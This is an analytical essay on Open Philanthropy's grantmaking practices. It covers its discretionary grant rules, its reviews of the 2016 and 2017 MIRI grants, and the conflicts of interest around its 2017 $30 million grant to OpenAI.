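Toner wrote about shares of a program officer's "grantmaking" and Karnofsky about shares of a "portfolio". Neither said whether they meant shares of money or of the number of grants, or what period the shares covered. Money seems more likely, though this is a guess, because a limit on the number of grants would not limit how much money a program officer could lose.

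GiveWell avoids the problem by setting its limits in dollars. As of August 2024, it gave each program officer on its malaria and new areas teams $750,000 a year for small discretionary grants, and those on its other research teams $500,000 each. It capped each grant at $250,000.

Read strictly, the 50/40/10 rule also makes a program officer's freedom depend on how many conventional grants she makes. Discretionary grants can be at most a tenth of the total, and grants that senior staff find convincing must be at least half, so $1 million of the former requires at least $5 million of the latter. A program officer who wanted to fund a strange idea would then have a reason to add safe grants to her portfolio, which is an odd incentive for a funder looking for hits. This probably mattered little in practice, since Karnofsky presented the rule as a loose principle and gave no sign that anyone tracked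 the percentages exactly.

### Agreement as a spot check

The rule was meant to help senior staff judge whether they could trust a program officer on grants they didn't understand. Karnofsky wanted senior staff to keep agreeing with enough of the officer's work to justify their confidence in her, and then to "extrapolate the rest".

An auditor does something similar when she checks a sample of a company's invoices, but she can pick the sample at random. Suppose 8 of a program officer's 40 grants are bad, meaning senior staff would reject them if they fully understood them. If senior staff studied 20 of the 40 at random, they would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of missing all 8. Finding 20 good grants would therefore be strong evidence about the other 20.

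Senior staff can't sample like this, because they can only evaluate the grants they understand. If all eight bad grants are among those they don't understand, they will find nothing wrong, however carefully they study the others.

Senior staff are more likely to notice some kinds of mistake than others. A program officer who cares about different outcomes from the donors, or who forgets to ask whether someone else would fund the work, will probably do the same in grants that are familiar to senior staff. Technical misjudgements are less likely to show there. Senior staff might agree with an AI program officer about ten grants to policy groups and learn almost nothing about how well she judges machine learning research. Karnofsky recognised that someone might represent the donors' values well in one area and poorly in another. But the rule applies to the portfolio as a whole, so strong agreement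 about policy grants could lead senior staff to trust her judgement on technical ones.

Favouritism is harder to catch, because a program officer who wants to help a friend can do so most safely through a grant that nobody else understands. Coefficient Giving now requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might create conflicts, and to disclose certain close relationships without being asked. These disclosures cover some of what the spot check misses, because an approver can ask about a friendship without understanding the research, but they still rely on the investigator to report honestly.

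Senior staff's agreement with a program officer is also not fully independent of her influence. Karnofsky said that he and Tuna often knew far less about a field than a new program officer did, and learned about it by questioning whatever seemed counterintuitive in her write-ups. The questions tested her, since a weak program officer might have answered them badly. But after a few years, senior staff might agree with her about AI safety partly because she had taught them the subject.

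The middle 40% gives senior staff some evidence about grants on unfamiliar subjects, because they can see how the program officer argues for them. But senior staff only have to be able to imagine agreeing, so a persuasive writer could get a bad grant approved.

This middle part depends more on the inference being sound than the discretionary 10% does. If the rule measures money, a program officer whose discretionary grants are all worthless wastes at most $2 million of her $20 million. A funder might accept that loss to try unusual ideas, even if it had little confidence in her judgement of them. The merely plausible grants could waste up to $8 million.

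If discretionary grants turned out about as well as the grants that had convinced senior staff, that would support the rule. Neither Toner nor Karnofsky reported such a comparison, and making one would take a long time because hits are rare and each program officer makes few discretionary grants.

### AI grants labelled discretionary

Open Philanthropy publicly labelled at least five of its AI grants, or small groups of grants, as discretionary. One was for AI Impacts, a group that researches strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 over two years in general support, based on an investigation by Daniel Dewey, then a program officer for AI. The money went through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

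This grant renewed earlier support. AI Impacts had received $32,000 in December 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017), so the discretionary grant was about three times as large. Open Philanthropy later gave the group another $50,000, in a grant that Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* dates to November 2020. Two different investigators handled that grant, and its published description did not call it discretionary.

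Open Philanthropy's largest discretionary grant to a single organisation was the $150,000 it recommended for MIRI's project to retrain programmers and other technical people for work on AI risk. MIRI planned to spend the money on guidance and on stipends that would let people leave their jobs for three to six months. The idea resembles the student programme that later became MATS. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* gives the award date as June 2018, the same month as the AI Impacts renewal.

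Dewey also used the category to support individual researchers and small events. During 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended scholarships for two AI researchers, covering tuition, living expenses and travel during their degrees. It also gave much smaller sums for two workshops. One sum helped cover travel and registration costs for a workshop on how to specify goals for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding them. The other went to Stanford University for a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, a major machine learning conference.

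Dewey investigated two other small grants that did not carry the label. One was a $100,000 gift for research on machine learning security led by Stanford professor Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramer. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* describes the other, a contribution to a prize for clear explanations of machine learning.

| Grant | Date | Amount | Investigator | Labelled discretionary |
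|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill Prize | March 2017 | $25,000 | Dewey | No |
| AI Impacts, renewal | June 2018 | $100,000 | Dewey | Yes |
| MIRI, retraining project | June 2018 | $150,000 | Claire Zabel | Yes |
| Two scholarships | 2018 | about $159,000 in total | Dewey | Yes |
| Workshop on goals for reinforcement learning | 2018 | $7,500 | Dewey | Yes |
| Stanford, for the NIPS security workshop | Not stated | $6,771 | Dewey | Yes |
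| Stanford, security research | Not stated | $100,000 | Dewey | No |
| AI Impacts, later support | November 2020 | $50,000 | Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra | No |

A grant's size did not determine whether it was discretionary. The AI Impacts renewal and the gift for security research were both for $100,000 and had the same investigator, yet only the renewal was discretionary. Senior staff may have found the security research convincing, in which case it would have counted towards the first 50%. Or Dewey may have used the shorter process for AI Impacts because the group was already a grantee. The published descriptions fit either explanation.

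These discretionary grants also look rather ordinary. Karnofsky and Tuna could very likely see some case for paying students' tuition or helping people attend a workshop. The rule lets a program officer make grants that senior staff would not understand, but it doesn't require every discretionary grant to be like this. Dewey seems to have used the category at least partly to save everyone time on small, uncontroversial requests. If so, we can't infer much from the label about how boldly he was choosing. Some of the grants may have been more contentious inside the organisation than their short public descriptions suggest.

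Those descriptions contain few reasons for the grants. The one for the AI Impacts renewal covers what the group would work on but not why Dewey thought it deserved the money. For the much smaller Distill Prize, Open Philanthropy published several expected benefits and its estimates of what would happen without its contribution, which outsiders can dispute. It gave a 60% chance that the organisers would run the prize equally well, a 30% chance that they would run it less well, and a 10% chance that it would not go ahead. The discretionary label does not fully explain the contrast, because Toner reported in March 2017 that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. She did not say how much an investigator had to write internally for a discretionary grant.

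Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* uses "discretionary" in a different sense. The $5 million grant, from March 2018, set up a separate fund for Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, to direct.

### Discretionary grants now

As of April 2026, Coefficient Giving still allowed discretionary grants, but they came from a small pool open only to certain senior program staff. The 2017 rule had given every program officer a share of a portfolio. The newer limit appears to be an amount of money rather than a share. Coefficient Giving has not published the size of the pool or said which members of its AI teams can use it.

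The pool may well be smaller than the old 10%. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move $30 million or more in a year, and a tenth of that would be at least $3 million. Few funders would call that a small pool for one person, although it might be small at Coefficient Giving's current scale.

In its account of hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving says that experienced staff can "approve" some discretionary grants quickly when the potential benefit is high. It mentions a grant that took three days from proposal to approval, but the text does not name the grant or its field, so the example is not evidence about AI grants in particular. The three days are also not directly comparable with the 12 days for Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient Giving counted from the first conversation, because a program officer may have known an applicant for months before a proposal exists.

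A grant approved in three days usually takes several more weeks to reach the applicant, because the organization paying it still has to carry out legal checks. The staff member's discretion replaces only Coefficient Giving's standard internal approval.

No published source shows whether the 50/40/10 rule is still in force. Neither of Coefficient Giving's current descriptions mentions it, and Karnofsky's essay now carries an editor's note that some of its content may be outdated. Toner's post still includes the rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule still applies. The organisation could have removed it when revising the post's sentence about who approves grants, but it also left in much other material about its early years.

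If the rule is still in use, it probably restricts AI program officers less than it once did. Karnofsky and Tuna oversaw every cause and could easily have failed to understand half of a technical portfolio. An approver who heads an AI team may already be familiar with most of the portfolio.

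## The MIRI grants of 2016 and 2017 and the depth of investigation

Trust in a program officer affects how much work goes into a grant as well as who approves it. In 2016 Toner described rough working guidelines under which Open Philanthropy investigated larger and higher-stakes grants more thoroughly. The more it trusted the grant investigator, the less investigation it generally needed. She acknowledged that thorough investigation uses scarce staff time and leaves applicants waiting when they need to make plans.

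Larger grants justify more investigation. If an inquiry has a one in ten chance of revealing that a grant would achieve nothing, it saves an average of $15,000 on a $150,000 grant and $300,000 on a $3 million grant. The larger saving could easily pay for a few hundred hours of expert time.

Karnofsky (2015) had already explained in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* how the investigation should change as grants grow. For a small "seed" grant, he wanted to be excited about either the idea or the people, since it is hard to evaluate either with confidence. For the largest grants, he thought Open Philanthropy should do what it could to evaluate both. He put a typical seed grant at $100,000 to $250,000, enough for a small team to work full-time for a year or two and build a track record that could justify a larger grant later.

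Open Philanthropy's first two grants to MIRI seem to reverse this policy. It did an unusually thorough investigation for a $500,000 grant in 2016, then gave $3.75 million the next year largely because of one favourable review.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and switched to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

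MIRI wanted a theory of probability that allows uncertainty about mathematical facts nobody has worked out, and hoped that such theories would help people understand how advanced AI systems reason. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Nobody knows this digit, so a probability of about 10% that it is a 7 seems reasonable, but traditional probability theory allows only 0 or 1 because the definition of π already determines the digit.

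Few people could judge MIRI's work, which came from outside academia and often fell between established subfields. Yet Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, when MIRI's budget was around $2 million. The grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Nick Beckstead, the program officer for scientific research, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work on the research agenda. MIRI sent them five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over older work, some of which might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers.

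Four of the five were written papers, and two technical advisers read each of them. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student.

Beckstead asked the outsiders about the quality of the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their scientific significance, so a professor could assess a proof without first forming a view on AI safety. He asked the advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more work like this would reduce the risks from AI.

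Meanwhile Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety, and spoke many times with MIRI's staff. Beckstead asked about management, staffing and budget. Open Philanthropy thus examined both the idea and the people, as Karnofsky had recommended for the biggest bets. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a whole day to discuss the research. Karnofsky, one of the two approvers at the time, could question the advisers himself instead of relying on the investigator's summary.

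The fifth result had a much lighter review. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote their own reviews. The result, which became very important a year later, was on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them.

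### What the reviewers found

Reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

That paper also impressed one of the advisers, who was nonetheless "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected future AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, in which case a problem about formal proofs would hardly arise. Open Philanthropy would have missed this objection if it had asked only whether the paper was good computer science.

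The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if researchers used deep learning to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety by communicating undiplomatically.

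Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-proving paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

### Why the grant was $500,000

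Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant because it had doubts about the research, but it recommended $500,000 for one year. It thought its assessment could be wrong, and that MIRI would bring more researchers and a wider range of ideas into a small field. It also gave MIRI credit for writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it.

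A minor reason for the grant was that MIRI's senior staff deserved compensation for the time the review had taken. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* describes a comparable payment that some of its teams may make when they have asked a lot of an applicant and then decided against a grant. The payment is generally up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each further hour. At the top rates, even 400 hours would come to about $100,000, so compensation could explain only part of a $500,000 grant.

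After the review, Open Philanthropy still felt that a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure that it thought would most accurately signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. The figure was also close to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers in the field. The reviewers' work therefore counted heavily against the largest grant but gave little guidance on how to choose among the smaller ones. Open Philanthropy had a committee help set the size of MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants.

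### MIRI's prediction about the reviews

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, published his answers in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
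| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (the theorem-proving paper) | 10% | 65% | 25% |

He had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good review. That isn't a serious failure of prediction, because his figures implied about a 50% chance that at least one of the four papers would get a good review, assuming one reviewer per paper and independent verdicts.

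MIRI also made the more troublesome claim that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work with MIRI for longer than they had time for. If so, a funder can learn very little about MIRI's progress from the fact that a reviewer was unimpressed.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group's research is valuable, and that a reviewer has a 20% chance of being impressed if it is valuable and a 10% chance if it isn't. An unimpressed review should lower the funder's estimate only to about 47%, while an impressed one should raise it to about 67%. About six independent unimpressed reviews would cancel out one impressed review. A funder could reasonably give more weight to one enthusiast than to several sceptics when the research is unusual.

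Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, thought good safety research might look unimpressive because he expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. That question is sensible for most mathematics, but if Yudkowsky was right, it could lead reviewers to undervalue the ideas that mattered.

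A group doing poor research could make the same prediction, and it would also come true. A commenter named Gregory raised this problem under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI and Dewey had spent a long time on the agenda. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

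His objection is strong, because a funder cannot just take the applicant's word that nobody else is able to judge the work. But Soares replied that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. Midway through, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and the document showed many misunderstandings. Some of the 100 hours were therefore spent misunderstanding each other, so the figure probably overstates how deeply Open Philanthropy had examined the research.

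Soares had also meant to warn Beckstead that the papers were weak evidence of what MIRI could do. Open Philanthropy's staff apparently took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and they gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers. MIRI had submitted another paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other selection criteria.

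Open Philanthropy considered MIRI's warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews apart from things it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers. It could perhaps have given a few reviewers much more time with MIRI, but that would have cost more, and people who spend weeks with a group may come to share its assumptions.

### The renewal in 2017

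Open Philanthropy had planned to renew the grant after a year and reassess it more thoroughly after two. In 2017, earlier than planned, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, with Beckstead again as the grant investigator. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review of the work on logical induction, which no outside reviewer had assessed in 2016. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both in the field and by at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

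After considering the advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, that the research was valuable. But it thought the case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable had become "much more robust", which is a fairly pure example of the reasoning behind hits-based giving.

However, a funder that keeps looking is more likely to find one good review. With the invented figures above, at least one of ten independent reviewers would be impressed by worthless research about 65% of the time. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people had assessed logical induction. Its earlier failure to find such an enthusiast suggests that it already knew the opinion of at least one other qualified person, so this review deserves somewhat less weight than it would on its own. Open Philanthropy did say that it would not generally make a comparable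 grant to any lab because of one review, and in this case it also relied on its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

The renewal also fell short of the test Open Philanthropy had set for the later reassessment. Open Philanthropy had said it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The favourable review mainly helped with the separate problem of judging the technical quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy cited no results from the machine learning programme in its published reasons. It committed three years of funding before the date when it had planned to revisit these questions.

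### Did the depth of investigation follow size?

The policy seems to have failed if we compare only the amounts awarded. The renewal was seven and a half times as large as the first grant, yet Open Philanthropy did not report a review comparable to the one in 2016. The organization may have done more work than its short public explanation describes.

The comparison looks different if we use the amount under consideration instead of the amount granted. Investigators have to decide how deeply to look before they know how much they will recommend. In 2016 the largest option was about $3 million over two years, close to the $3.75 million MIRI eventually received over three. A thorough investigation of a possible $3 million grant fits the policy well, even though the final grant was much smaller.

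Staff could also draw on the 2016 review when they considered the renewal. They already knew MIRI's leaders and had heard the main arguments about its agenda, so repeating the review would probably have taught them little. Together the two grants came to $4.25 million, so the 2016 review cost little relative to the money it helped to direct. But that review had left the agenda's relevance in doubt, and the new evidence did not remove the doubt.

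The strangeness of the research also made the investigation more demanding. Toner's guidelines allow less investigation when senior staff trust the investigator, but here the investigators weren't confident that they understood the research, so they had to rely on the judgement of advisers and professors. In 2018 MIRI received the $150,000 discretionary grant for retraining programmers through the shorter approval process. That project was much easier to understand, but it was also much smaller, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in scrutiny was due to novelty.

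In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants, and it also worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By the time it renewed the grant, it had made several more AI grants, including $30 million for OpenAI, and it worried less. This could explain part of the increase even if its opinion of the research had not changed.

Open Philanthropy's opinion also mattered to MIRI's other donors. MIRI's fundraiser in autumn 2016 brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000, though later donations made up the difference. Gregory suspected that the critical assessment had put donors off. Soares thought there could be many reasons for the shortfall, including that donors expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI on its own. If Gregory was right, the review affected money that Open Philanthropy did not control, which was another reason to do the review carefully.

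Gregory had also bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He lost, and the money went to MIRI. He took some comfort in thinking that MIRI must be doing better than he had supposed, although most of the experts Open Philanthropy consulted remained unconvinced.

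## The OpenAI grant of 2017 and conflicts of interest at the top

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, sixty times the size of its first grant to MIRI. The grant also raised a problem that the MIRI review had not, because the staff member with the closest personal ties to OpenAI was Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit AI laboratory, less than two years old. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, and a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment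 (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris a year later that the board seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was filling it.

### The case for $30 million

Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. It wanted to work closely with a laboratory outside academia and government that employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Karnofsky said in 2018 that philanthropic money could make little difference at most industry laboratories. OpenAI did similar work as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity".

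Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the grant's size. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Plans for ten or more years ahead are unreliable, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory might be more useful than any single line of research. The partnership could also make safety work a more respectable career. And since OpenAI had other large donors, Open Philanthropy did not have to worry much about making OpenAI dependent on one funder.

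These are reasons to pay a lot for a relationship with OpenAI, but they don't explain why the price was $30 million rather than $10 million or $60 million. Open Philanthropy did not report whether OpenAI would have offered the seat for less. It wrote that communicating its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult", which is consistent with Karnofsky's view that the best grants are often hard to justify in writing. Still, it had published anonymised expert reviews to explain a $500,000 grant to MIRI, and it published nothing comparable for the OpenAI grant.

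The published case also doesn't mention the most obvious way the grant could do harm, which is that the money might bring dangerous systems closer, since most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. Karnofsky later told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that for big decisions his organisation often tried very hard to understand the downsides. Staff may well have discussed this risk internally, since program officers normally had to write down the best case against a grant.

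### What Open Philanthropy disclosed and left out

Open Philanthropy ended its explanation of the grant with a short note on relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, were now researchers at OpenAI. They were still technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Good Ventures' notice of the grant doesn't mention these relationships.

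Open Philanthropy placed OpenAI among the two most suitable laboratories in large part because of its technical advisers' views, but it did not say which advisers it had asked. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, they were helping a funder assess their own employer. Others could confirm OpenAI's technical standing fairly easily, but it was much harder to confirm whether its leaders would listen to a new director about safety. On that question, an employee's opinion is better informed but also less neutral.

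Open Philanthropy did not name the grant investigator, though it said this person had reviewed the public explanation but had not written it. It also did not say who approved the grant, or whether Karnofsky or the two advisers recused themselves from any part of the decision. Karnofsky and Tuna were then the two approvers, so he may have approved this grant, but he could also have recused himself without Open Philanthropy mentioning it.

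### When the approver has the conflict

Suppose a program officer proposes a $300,000 grant to a small research group where her fiancé's brother works, and she tells her approver about the relationship. The approver doesn't know the brother, so he doesn't share her bias, however strong it may be. He can discount her enthusiasm, ask a colleague for a second opinion or give the investigation to someone else.

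The conflict of interest in the OpenAI grant involved Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. If he investigated the grant himself, only Tuna could have given an independent approval. If someone else investigated it, that person worked in an organisation he ran and knew that he was about to join OpenAI's board. It would have taken some courage to report that OpenAI, which employed Karnofsky's future brother-in-law, was not worth $30 million. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that people who want a philanthropist's approval hold back criticism, so he might do the wrong thing and never find out. He was talking mainly about people outside the organisation, but staff have similar reasons to keep quiet.

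This leaves Tuna and Moskovitz as the check. They did not always defer to Karnofsky. In the same interview, he said that he was keener than they were on giving individuals money to grant at their own discretion, and that Open Philanthropy was therefore moving more slowly on this than he would have with his own money. But an independent approver also needs independent information. If Tuna's picture of OpenAI came mostly from Karnofsky and his advisers, she could have absorbed their bias even without a personal stake in the grant.

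### The 2016 defence of close ties

About a year before the grant, Karnofsky had argued in his essay on hits-based giving that a funder should not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He gave himself as an example. His interest in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it. If he made his friends recuse themselves from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose the opinions he valued most. When a few grants account for most of the good, a funder loses too much by excluding the people most likely to suggest them.

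He accepted that friendships could distort his organisation's judgement and listed five safeguards:

- Staff always disclose relevant connections to the decision-makers.
- They actively look for other viewpoints, including the best counterarguments.
- Key staff try to understand the most important issues themselves, where practical, instead of relying on friends and advisers.
- They ask how their relationships might be distorting their view.
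- They get input from colleagues who have no such relationships.

The safeguards suit a conflicted program officer better than a conflicted chief executive. Disclosure to the decision-makers achieves little if the main decision-maker is the person with the tie, although it would have informed Tuna of the tie. In line with the second safeguard, Open Philanthropy consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations about OpenAI, but it did not report any objections they raised or mention asking for the views of staff who had no connection to the people involved. Self-examination is a weak defence against a bias one can't feel, and outsiders can't tell how seriously Karnofsky asked himself the fourth question.

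Karnofsky's argument also doesn't show that he should have kept a vote on the grant. It shows, at most, that a funder should listen to its friends and be willing to give them money. He could have proposed the partnership, explained his reasons and then left the decision to Tuna and a colleague with no ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy would have lost only his vote, though in a small organisation that might still have been a serious loss, because few others there could have matched his knowledge of the subject. They might also have deferred to him, making his recusal a formality.

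### What the critics objected to

Some early observers thought the board seat was a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued instead that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that people deciding where to put resources a year later would take it as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

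One reader replied that pledges are not cash, so the grant might have been important to OpenAI's budget. Hoffman answered that, in that case, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. Another reader, who disclosed a friendship with someone who linked the two organisations, thought Hoffman had no evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement. This reader said OpenAI already had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted.

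The money seems to have mattered more than the 3% figure suggests. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total expenses of roughly $32 million. One year's instalment from Open Philanthropy would have covered almost a third of that. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Elon Musk, the laboratory's best-known backer, donated $38 million in its early years, so Open Philanthropy's contribution was not far below his.

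Other critics focused on the relationships. One was confident that Karnofsky sincerely believed the grant would do more good than harm, but argued that nobody's judgement is reliable when they have a severe conflict of interest and the decision is close. Overestimating a grant's benefits by 10% doesn't change the decision if the benefits are twice the harms, but it turns a rejection into an approval if the benefits are 5% below the harms. Funding a laboratory that both advances AI and cares about safety looks much more like the close case.

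Another complaint concerned whom Open Philanthropy had consulted. Its advisers on MIRI mostly favoured machine learning, so they were inclined to criticise MIRI's more theoretical approach. Open Philanthropy did not appear to have given sceptics of machine learning a similar role for OpenAI, which worked in that field. Someone critical of deep learning replied that the grant was a good idea anyway, but agreed that the public explanation did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy.

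I think the complaint about advisers is weaker than the one about Karnofsky's position. Open Philanthropy had spoken with safety-focused organisations, and some of them may have voiced this scepticism. But none of them could substitute for an approver with no personal connection to the grantee.

### The replies and the question of what the money changed

Karnofsky defended the grant when Patel asked him about it. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and considered that a drawback. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable". He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in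 early decisions.

Someone who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky gave a more detailed defence. This person thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without Open Philanthropy. OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its fundraising and the for-profit company it launched in 2019, though its original donors might have given more instead. On this view, the grant did not speed up AI and might even have slowed it by letting OpenAI remain purely a nonprofit for longer.

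A sceptic objected that frontier research depends partly on luck, and that money buys more attempts. He imagined OpenAI drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that would attract much larger investors. With $100 million, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough. The $30 million grant would raise that to about 73%, a substantial difference. If OpenAI really had access to the whole $1 billion, success would have been nearly certain already and the grant would have added almost nothing. The defender rejected the analogy because, in his experience, investors would fund a laboratory based on its story and smaller milestones, without waiting for one great result.

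The calculation therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised money elsewhere. Given its founders' reputations, it could probably have raised a good deal. If so, the grant's direct financial value was small, and its justification rests almost entirely on the board seat.

There is little evidence of what the board seat achieved. The same defender said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changes. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy staff member believed the seat had led to improvements but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he did not think it appropriate to separate his contribution from OpenAI's.

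In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask, among other things, whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities. A year later, Karnofsky said he would be happy to keep supporting OpenAI if it was a good influence, and did not care whether Open Philanthropy deserved any of the credit. His test for renewal is a sensible way to decide whether an organisation is worth funding, but it would not have measured the value of the board seat, or whether the $30 million got Open Philanthropy anything it wouldn't have had without the grant.

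### Keeping the decision apart from its results

OpenAI became one of the world's most important AI companies, as Open Philanthropy had thought it might. Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice presidents there, then left and helped found Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left OpenAI's board, citing the potential conflict with Anthropic. He now works at Anthropic, as Wiblin notes in a later interview. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which by then included Toner, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

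People have used these events both to attack and to defend the grant, but Open Philanthropy knew of none of them in March 2017. The Amodeis' promotions make the earlier relationships look worse, but they are not evidence that anyone offered or expected the jobs when Open Philanthropy made its decision. Even a very good outcome would not have shown that the relationships had no influence, because a biased process can choose a good grant.

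Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships but published no account of how it handled the conflict of interest, and it can be criticised for that omission without hindsight.

### From public to internal disclosure

Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing this kind of information, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Investigators still had to disclose potentially relevant relationships internally, and the people approving grants considered them before deciding. But public explanations of grants generally no longer mentioned them, and Open Philanthropy removed most of the old disclosures from its website.

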